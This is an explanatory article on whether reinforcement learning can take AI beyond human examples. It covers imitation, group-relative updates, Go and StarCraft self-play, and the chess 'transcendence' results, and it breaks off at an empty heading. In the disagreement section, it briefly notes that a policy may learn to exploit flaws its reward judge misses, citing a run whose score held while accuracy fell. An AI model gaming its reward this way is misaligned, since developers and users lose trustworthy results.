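# Whether reinforcement learning can take AI beyond human examples in open-ended software and design work

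## How AI systems learn from examples and from reward

Developers train AI systems to do tasks in two main ways. In imitation learning, the system learns to reproduce what people did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system learns by trial and error. It makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. Most of the AI systems that write software in 2026 have been trained in both ways. Because RL needs only a way to score the work, rather than examples of it, it can in principle lead to work that no example contained. AI researchers disagree about whether it does so for tasks like creating a new application or designing a web page, where nobody can put an exact number on quality.

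### Copying what people wrote

Imitation is easiest to see in robots. In the Communications of the ACM article *Robot, Teach Thyself!*, Carnegie Mellon roboticist Changliu Liu explains, "You give the robot both the situation and the correct action." Each example is called a demonstration. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the correct action is the next word.

Suppose a programmer once wrote the line `average = total / len(prices)`. During training the model receives everything up to `len(` and gives a probability to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. If it gives `prices` a probability of 0.3, training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the 0.3 rises. The same thing happens at the next token, and at trillions more. Written out, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

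$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{human text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y$ when it follows the text $x$. The formula has no term for whether the program works. If the programmer divided by the wrong number, training raises the probability of the wrong number.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of learning from examples. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). About 10 trillion tokens of the team's data were synthetic, meaning other models had written or reworked them, so a new model now gets many of its human examples indirectly, through other models' text.

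After pretraining, a model continues text rather than answering requests. Asked for a function that parses dates, it may produce a forum reply complaining that the question has already been asked. Developers therefore run a second, much smaller round of imitation on demonstrations of the behaviour they want, which are either instructions paired with good responses or full records of someone solving a task. This fine-tuning tends to be quick and stable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a long record of training runs on a handful of graphics processors, describes one run that raised the model's accuracy at predicting the demonstrations' next token from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps.

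Verma also describes what such a model can fail to learn. He fine-tuned one on thousands of search records in which the searcher read the results, found them inadequate, searched again with a better query and only then answered. On a real question, the trained model wrote a good query, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate searching but not to judge when to search again. This is one anecdote about a small model, but it shows the kind of gap that developers hope RL will close.

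### Eight attempts at one small program

In RL, the model trains on text that it generates itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and for a coding agent it can be long. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a series of actions that read files, edit them and run commands, with the final state of the codebase as the result. The reward is a number that measures how good the rollout was. A verifiable reward comes from an exact check, such as the result of a game, a test suite or a proof checker.

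In an invented example, the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Ten tests check the function, six on lists of odd length and four on lists of even length, and the reward is the share of tests that pass. The policy writes eight programs.

| Program | What it does | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts, handles odd and even lengths | 1.0 | +0.5 |
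| B | Forgets to sort | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| C | Sorts, always takes the upper middle number | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| D | Does not run | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| E | Calls the language's own median function | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| F | Sorts, always takes the lower middle number | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| G | Returns the mean | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| H | Sorts the numbers as if they were words | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The eight rewards average 0.5. Training now raises the probability of each program that scored above that average and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the values in the last column. Suppose that these are the only programs the policy can write and that it starts with a 12.5% chance of writing each. One deliberately large update adds the last column to the logarithm of each probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. Programs A and E rise to 19.4% each, and D falls to 7.1%. The policy's expected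 reward on its next attempt rises from 0.50 to 0.62, without anyone having shown it a correct program.

The expected reward is exactly what RL maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a task drawn from the set of training tasks $D$, $y$ is a rollout that the policy itself produces, and $R$ is the reward. For a group of $G$ rollouts on the same task, the group-relative update moves the weights in the direction

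$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make rollout $i$ more likely. Imitation uses the same expression, with a human text in place of $y_i$ and a weight of 1 in place of the bracket. So RL changes where the text comes from, and it allows the weight to be negative. Every token in a rollout shares the one weight. The perfectly good lines in program H become a little less likely along with the bad one, and only over many rollouts, as good lines turn up more often in programs that pass, does the credit settle where it belongs.

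Subtracting the average adjusts for task difficulty, since a reward of 0.6 could be good on a hard task or poor on an easy one. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less compute because it instead compares each attempt with the others at the same task. All the attempts face the same difficulty, so the comparison cancels it out.

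The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for the table above would turn +0.5 into about +1.4. Cursor's researchers dropped the division because it magnifies trivial differences. If seven programs score 1.00 and the eighth scores 0.99 because it is slightly verbose, the plain weight on the eighth is about −0.009. The divided weight is about −2.6, which is larger in magnitude than any weight the broken program D would receive. Most versions also limit how far one update can move a token's probability, and Verma gives about 20% as a typical limit.

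The choice of reward shapes what the policy learns, even on a task this small. Many developers give a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, programs A and E get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25, so training discourages program C, which is one step from correct, as strongly as program D, which does not run.

### Why the policy must already succeed sometimes

If all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. A policy that solves a task one time in a thousand has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, compared with 83% for a policy that solves it one time in five.

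Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, isolated the problem with a puzzle in which a small language model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. With three branches of three steps, the model began at about 20% success and learned the task with all four RL methods tested. With ten branches of ten steps, it began at zero and stayed there with all four methods, including three designed to give a denser signal or more varied attempts. Mixing in graphs with five branches of five steps made training succeed with no change to the algorithm. The choice of easier tasks mattered, because after practice on graphs with only two branches, the model tended to explore two branches of the large graph and then commit to an answer.

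Another remedy works for code. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) covers programming tasks on which no rollout had passed all the tests. Rewarding the policy for the share of tests passed, as in the median example, let it start improving. The improvement soon levelled off, so the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to rewarding only solutions that passed every test.

Even when some attempts succeed, an AI system learns little from a group in which nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, train software-engineering agents on groups of eight attempts, or rollouts, and count the pairs of one success and one failure that can be compared in each group. Four passes out of eight give 16 pairs, and one pass gives 7. They moved groups towards an even split by starting mostly failing groups from the opening of a successful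 rollout, and mostly passing groups from the opening of a failed one. A model with 14 billion parameters then matched the ordinary method's best score on a benchmark of real software bugs in half the time.

For these reasons, RL usually starts from a model trained by imitation. Verma's first RL run stayed at a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. His search agent also got stuck, with every query malformed, until he fine-tuned it on a few hundred well-formed examples. The reward function was the same as before, but the agent's attempts now differed from one another, which was enough for RL to start working.

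### The stages of training a coding model

The standard training order is pretraining, then fine-tuning on demonstrations, then RL on human preferences, then RL on verifiable rewards. Verma's explanation is mostly practical. Imitation is stable and takes less compute than RL, which is fragile because the model has to write out whole attempts before it learns anything from them. It therefore makes sense to learn as much as possible through imitation first.

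Coding models get extra imitation training on code before the later stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes continued training on about 10 million examples, each pairing a reported software issue with the code change submitted for it. Cursor started from another company's open model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further on a mix that was mostly code. In a trial on a smaller model, Cursor found that versions that predicted code better before RL earned more reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

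Machines increasingly produce the demonstrations that follow. NVIDIA used more than 7 million training samples for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and the ones on fixing real software issues were recordings of another company's coding model at work.

RL on preferences is used for qualities with no right answer, such as tone or helpfulness. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and scores outputs during training. RL on verifiable rewards works at scale much as in the median example. NVIDIA trained a model across 21 environments that included mathematics, code and puzzles. At each step, it drew 256 tasks and had the model attempt each one 16 times. In a separate stage, the model repaired real codebases and received a reward of 1 if its repair passed the tests and 0 if it didn't.

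In practice, the order of these stages varies. NVIDIA put its dedicated preference stage last, after the verifiable rewards, and the GLM-5 team also left RL for human style until near the end. The K2 Team ran RL in five separate domains, merged the results into one model, and then trained it on another round of demonstrations to fill the gaps. When researchers compare a model before and after RL, they call the earlier version the base model, whether it has only been pretrained or has also been trained on demonstrations.

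The verifiable-reward stage has grown the fastest. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called it the major new stage of 2025. By his account, it gave so much capability for the money that laboratories used computing power on it that they had meant for pretraining.

### Where people disagree

Few people doubt that RL can do better than its examples in some domains, most clearly in board games, where a program can play against itself and the rules decide who won. Verma gives the general reason, which is that a policy learning from its own scored attempts is no longer limited by its demonstrator, only by how well the reward measures quality. The reward can measure quality badly even when an exact answer exists. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

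Developers have handled tasks with no exact answer in different ways. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how JetBrains restricted RL for its coding model to tasks that a program can check, so that a reward model's errors could not obscure the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that includes a stage for open-ended quality, judged by a reward model.

Suppose the request is a web page for a neighbourhood bakery instead of a median function. The policy produces eight pages. All of them load and list the opening hours, but a good designer would still rank them from dull to excellent. The group-relative update would work on these pages exactly as it did on the eight programs if somebody could supply the rewards. Optimists think that human choices, or models trained to predict them, can supply rewards good enough to train a policy to make better pages than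 people have made. Sceptics expect the policy to learn which flaws the judge misses instead of how to make better pages.

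## Whether imitation sets a ceiling

People usually justify the extra expense and fragility of reinforcement learning by arguing that a system that copies people cannot do better than they do. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard explanation that, without a reward or another corrective signal, nothing in the training can carry the system past the expert's limitations, so even a perfect imitator stops at the expert's level. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), likewise notes that imitators are not generally meant to find better solutions than the expert. Whether they are right depends on what "better" means.

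### Four meanings of "better than people"

Suppose a hundred programmers answer a long list of coding questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Saying that the model has exceeded its human examples could mean that it scores higher than the average programmer, or higher than the best one. It could also mean that the model has written a program better than any that people have made so far, or only that it does equally good work faster or for less money.

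Imitation can produce a faster version of an expert system. *Going Beyond Expert Performance* describes training a fast neural network to copy the decisions of a slow, complicated algorithm, which keeps the algorithm's expertise and removes most of the computation.

The comparisons of quality need more care. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, wrote several of them as formulas. Restated for scores, with $r_i(x)$ as the expected score of programmer $i$ on question $x$, three of his bars line up in order of height:

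$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_x\big[r_i(x)\big]\;\le\;\max_i\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r_i(x)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_i r_i(x)\big]$$

Three increasingly high standards are the average programmer, the best programmer in a group, and an imaginary team that passes each question to whichever member answers it best. The team can score much higher than its best member. If Ann gets 90% of database questions and 60% of graphics questions right, and Bob does the reverse, each scores 75% on an even mix, while the team scores 90%. The best work yet made is a higher standard still, because somebody outside the group may have done better.

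### Silver and Sutton's argument

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known argument against relying on imitation. Silver formerly led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Sutton won the Turing Award.

Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that is good enough to improve a strong system. Existing human data also doesn't include new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, which lie beyond what people currently understand. To make such discoveries, a system needs a new source of data that improves as the system does. Silver and Sutton think a strong learner soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data. An agent's own experience keeps improving with the agent, because a more skilful agent reaches situations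 that a weaker one never did.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through trial and error with the proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton add a thought experiment. A system that had learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by the spirits in things, and one that had learned from the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, and a system that only copies their reasoning cannot make such a move. Silver and Sutton also expect the judgement of human raters to hold a learner back.

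Silver and Sutton grant that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but say that on its own it probably cannot give superhuman ability across many important subjects. This is a weaker claim than saying that an imitator can never beat its teacher. Silver now has a commercial stake in their argument. He founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn beyond human-generated data, and Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced that it was backing the company.

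### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are around 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up this text between 2026 and 2032. The K2 Team's pretraining text, including the synthetic part, is about a twentieth of the central estimate.

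The same research group, Epoch AI, has revised its forecast before. In 2022 it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It then learned that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which multiplied its estimate of usable text by five, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate again by two to five. Even if the supply of new text stopped, progress would not end at once, according to Villalobos and colleagues, because developers could train larger models on the same text for a while.

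AI laboratories are acting as if they have already made the easy gains from text. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit the major recent gains in capability to computing power spent on RL, though they add that pretraining is still improving. But a shortage of text is a weak argument for a ceiling, because it limits how thoroughly a model can learn what people know but doesn't show where an imitator with unlimited text would stop. For Silver, the shortage may not be the main point. Physics World reported that he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving a system existing human knowledge leaves out the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

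### Why a copy can beat the people it copies

Suppose many programmers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given line of code can crash, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right 78% of the time with three programmers, 92% with eleven, and more than 99.99% with 101.

A model that imitates this crowd perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.7. If it picks answers at random with those probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, like its teachers. If it always gives the most likely answer, it is right almost every time. Developers choose between these behaviours with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the right answer's probability at 70%, 0.5 raises it to 84%, and 0.1 raises it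 to 99.98%.

All of this depends on the programmers' mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that every programmer gives the same wrong answer to 30% of the questions because of a shared misunderstanding. The model then gives those wrong answers too, and its score stays at 70% however many programmers it imitates. Shared errors can even make the model worse than the programmers it imitates. If 60% of programmers make the same mistake on a question, a programmer picked at random avoids it 40% of the time, but a model that always gives the most common answer never does.

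A model that imitates a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. He fitted a simple equation to predict each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical equation matched the diagnoses slightly better than the typical psychologist did, with a correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. Goldberg's explanation was that the equations removed the day-to-day inconsistency in people's judgements.

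Averaging all 29 judgements gave 0.35, and an equation fitted to that average did no better, at 0.33, because the averaging had already removed most of the random error. Both fell short of the best single psychologist, at 0.39. An equation fitted directly to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. That last figure is somewhat inflated because Goldberg fitted and scored the equation on the same patients, but the order is what one would expect. Imitation removed random error from the judgements, and learning from the actual outcomes improved accuracy further.

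### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on chess. They started from about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and made three training sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. On each set they trained a language model with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models received no board, rules or player ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

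The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three reduced levels rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. They used a temperature of 0.001, at which a model almost always plays the move it gives the highest probability. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500, so both were rated higher than every player in their training data.

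The improvement came from lowering the sampling temperature, as the researchers' theory had predicted. They proved that if every teacher is equally likely to have supplied each example, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 has an expected score equal to the average of its teachers' scores, so it can never beat the best of them, even with infinite data. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Most of the gain came from a few positions where a weak player is likely to blunder.

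The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from were too alike. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes scattered mistakes, because the 1500 player lacks some of the stronger player's skill. In positions common enough to measure, the variety of moves fell as the rating cap rose, which fits this explanation, though with only three models it's hard to rule out others. The researchers caution that they have shown the removal of errors, which is not evidence that an imitator can find solutions a human expert could not.

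### New results from known parts

A model can beat its best teacher by combining several teachers' expertise, not only by averaging away their mistakes. Suppose Ann knows databases and Bob knows graphics, and each answers 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 60% in the other's. A model that answers database questions like Ann and graphics questions like Bob beats them both. This works only if people write mostly about what they know. If Ann and Bob each write half of the answers in both subjects, a model that samples from the mixture averages 75% across the two subjects, the same as either of them. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, it averages 84%.

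Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built a small artificial world to study such cases. They took a network of facts, replaced the real names with invented ones, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, some true and some false. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right but their errors were random, a model trained on their paragraphs got more than 80% right. Voting became unreliable when non-experts shared misconceptions. But the model still came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly within their own fields, even when each had only 1% of the facts right.

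A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company, and another might know where that person was born. Neither could say where the company's founder was born, but a model that learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues' model had learned nearly all the individual facts, but it got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. When it wrote out the intermediate step (the founder's name, in this example) before answering, it got over 60%. So this small model could combine knowledge from different experts without RL, but not reliably.

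Cunningham points out that Catalan made up 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, yet the model answered questions in Catalan fairly well. This implies that it could answer some questions whose answers no Catalan speaker knew. He also admitted in 2023 that he had not yet found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could.

Human records may hold more than the people who wrote them understood. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a model that has to predict the next position of Mars in the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion, but a model that had would predict his notes better, so training would favour it. In principle, then, a model could learn more from imitating Brahe than he knew. However, the same page notes that language models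 trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. It also mentions the new mathematical work that AI systems have begun to do, but this is weak evidence about imitation alone because developers also train those systems with RL.

Silver and Sutton's premise that discoveries lie outside human data is therefore true by definition of the finished discovery, but not necessarily of its parts. When the data contains all the parts, an imitator can sometimes assemble them. Much new software combines existing parts in this way, and many new web pages combine familiar layouts, typefaces and colours in ways nobody has tried.

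### Slips on long tasks

An imitator can also do worse than the people it learned from. If it takes the right action 99% of the time and a task has 100 steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it notices and fixes half of its mistakes, the chance of finishing with none left unfixed is about 61%.

Repair is just what imitation tends not to teach. Suppose a coding agent edits the wrong file. The programmers whose work it copied rarely did that, so it has few examples of what to do next, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track. In the worst case, the agent loses everything after its first slip. With a slip rate of $\varepsilon$ and a task of $H$ steps, a slip at step $t$ costs about $H-t$ steps of reward, and adding up over all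 the steps gives a loss of roughly

$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t)\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

At a slip rate of 1%, this comes to about half a step of reward on a ten-step task and about two steps on a twenty-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. Robots can do worse because their movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that their errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, though demonstrations that cover enough different situations prevent this.

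The outlook is better for language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the kind of training objective that language models use. They found that the shortfall need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward is on a fixed scale and the model can represent what the expert does. The 37% figure assumes that the slip rate stays at 1% however long the task is. But a longer demonstration contains more examples of the expert's behaviour, so a model that learns from it can make fewer slips per step. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walking robot and a player of an Atari game did about as well relative to the expert on long tasks as on short ones. Results from small language experiments were mostly similar, with more exceptions. How much slips matter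 for a coding agent therefore has to be measured, and the 37% figure illustrates a risk rather than predicting the outcome.

The standard fix, a method called DAgger, helps clarify Silver and Sutton's third step, that new data must come from the agent's own experience. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that the learner acts for itself, an expert labels the correct action in each situation it reached, and developers retrain it on the enlarged set of examples. The learner practises on its own mistakes but receives no reward. Experience alone can therefore correct mistakes, but it does not take the learner past the expert who labels the actions.

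To surpass the expert, the learner has to try things the expert did not do. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025) added this kind of exploration to an imitation method by giving agents a bonus for entering situations that they were uncertain about or that lay off the path of the demonstrations. The agents outscored the expert on Atari games and simulated movement tasks. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei also argues for moving beyond demonstrations, because they suit the demonstrator's strengths, which differ from a language model's. He would use imitation only to get the model started.

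### Where the ceiling still holds

Imitation sets no ceiling on speed or cost, and the average demonstrator's skill is not much of a ceiling either, as long as people make at least some of their mistakes independently. An imitator can surpass even the best demonstrator when the demonstrators make different mistakes or have different expertise, but not when they share a blind spot or lack the same skill, as seems to have happened with the chess players rated near 1500.

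Imitation is most limiting when the goal is work better than anything yet made, partly because of low-temperature sampling, the same technique that helps an imitator outperform the people it learned from. Suppose that in some chess position 60% of players make a sound move, 39% make a poor one, and 1% find a brilliant sacrifice that wins the game. A model that imitates them and samples at a temperature of 0.5 makes the poor move about 30% of the time and the sacrifice about 0.02% of the time. Low temperature suppresses whatever is rare, including exceptional work. In RL, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including the sacrifice, and if that attempt wins, training makes the sacrifice more likely, however rare it was.

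An imitator can sometimes find the sacrifice without further training, by playing at a higher temperature and using test-time search, in which a system makes many attempts at a task and compares them. Compounding probabilities, which hurt on long tasks, help here, since a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred. A fast imitator that uses little compute can make that many attempts. But the search still needs a way to pick out the successful attempt, which imitation does not provide. In board games the rules determine which attempt won, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, became stronger than its predecessor, which had started from human games.

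## How self-play passed the best human players

AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results. DeepMind's earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human players, and one of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook that version after 36 hours of training.

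### A teacher that improves with its student

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, along with a value between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program improves on the network's suggestions with a tree search, which tries out continuations in a simulation of the game. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move $a$ with the highest total of

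$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability the network assigns to move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions they reached. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path.

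Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After 16 simulations, nine have tried A, with an average value of 0.1; five have tried B, with an average of 0.4; and two have tried C, with an average of −0.2. If $c$ is 1, the totals are 0.34, 0.60 and −0.07, so the next simulation tries B even though the network gave A the highest probability. After 1,600 simulations, the counts might be 200, 1,350 and 50. Early in a game, the program picks moves at random, with probabilities proportional to these counts, to vary the positions. Later, it plays the move with the highest count.

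Training then adjusts the weights to lower

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 if not, $v$ is the value the network predicted, $\pi(a)$ is the share of simulations that tried move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the network's own probability for it. (A small extra term stops the weights from growing too large.) In the example, training pushes the network's probability for B from 30% towards 84%.

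The term with the logarithm is the same objective used to pretrain a language model, except that the examples come from the search instead of human authors. So AlphaGo Zero learns by imitating a search that improves during training. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better examples. The results of finished games keep the program from merely reinforcing its own evaluations, because the rules of Go determine who won.

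The best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself at a time. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it considers poor. This gives it a chance to find rare but brilliant moves that low-temperature imitation suppresses.

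### The same network trained on human games

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in games between human amateurs on the KGS Go server. They then tested the networks on professional games.

| Network | Training time | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, human games | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
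| Smaller network, self-play | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who won the professionals' games. For reference, always guessing an even chance would give an error of 0.25 in the last column. That column is not a completely fair comparison, because the researchers gave winner prediction a low weight when they trained on human games.

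After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same match conditions, and won 100–0. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. It had already rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and it later tended to play variations that nobody had known instead. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only much later in training.

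A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used features that people had designed by hand, so the human games may not account for the whole gap. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so a program that starts from human examples can still surpass humans if it then trains with RL.

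Much of the strength still came from searching during play. Without search, the larger network was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

DeepMind then applied the method to other games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). This program, AlphaZero, generated its games with the newest network and dropped the 400-game test, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A later program, MuZero, learned without being given the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program without using search during training. It reached about the level of the original AlphaGo in five months on seven graphics processors.

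### Four properties of Go

The search uses Go's exact rules to work out which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. MuZero could learn to predict both, but only because the real game always followed the same rules.

A computer can also simulate Go exactly, using little computing power. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing 4.9 million games one after another at 0.4 seconds a move would take about 12 years. AlphaGo Zero finished them in three days because many copies could play at once.

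A game has an unambiguous result, though in Go this depended on the choice of scoring rules. Human scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the borders of each territory are settled, so Silver and colleagues trained with a stricter set made for computers. Programming contests have results almost as clear, but a web page for a bakery has no final score.

Finally, in self-play the opponent is always as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only a champion loses every game, so the rewards never differ. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games at any skill level, and RL works best with that even split.

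This last property is most useful when one player's gain is the other's loss. When a program has to cooperate with people, self-play without human data may not produce behaviour that works well with them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which applies self-play to software bugs, makes this point by citing research on the negotiation game Diplomacy.

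### Why StarCraft II still needed human games

StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, has all four properties, but it is slower to simulate than Go. A player also has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with 362 in Go, and cannot see most of what the opponent is doing.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why plain self-play got stuck in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops. Switching to aircraft helps only after thousands of correct steps to build them and fly them well, and a clumsy attempt makes the program lose more often. Random exploration will almost never complete the sequence. Because the program plays against a copy of itself, one side still wins every game and gets a reward, but the winner may just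 be the better of two players who know the same few tactics.

DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. That alone put it above 84% of human players. During RL, the researchers penalised it for drifting too far from its human-trained version and sometimes rewarded it for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player had. In a simplified experiment on one map, the program was rated 1,540 with all of this human data and 149 without it. The game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418.

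The researchers also had to change the self-play. In StarCraft II, strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so a program that plays only its latest self may cycle through strategies without improving overall. AlphaStar trained in a league of almost 900 past and present players, some of which, called exploiters, were there to find weaknesses in the main programs. DeepMind (2019) notes that the league's starting agents had all been trained on human games.

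After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. That put it in the top league, but doesn't show that it could beat the best professionals. It also played under anonymous accounts, so the tests didn't measure how it would do against opponents who could study it over many games.

The need for human data may depend on the game and on computing power. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* found human data critical in 2019, but *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learned a much simpler strategy game without human demonstrations or a league of rival agents. The program held the top of the public rankings during a two-month trial and beat the strongest human players.

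### How far ahead of people Go programs are

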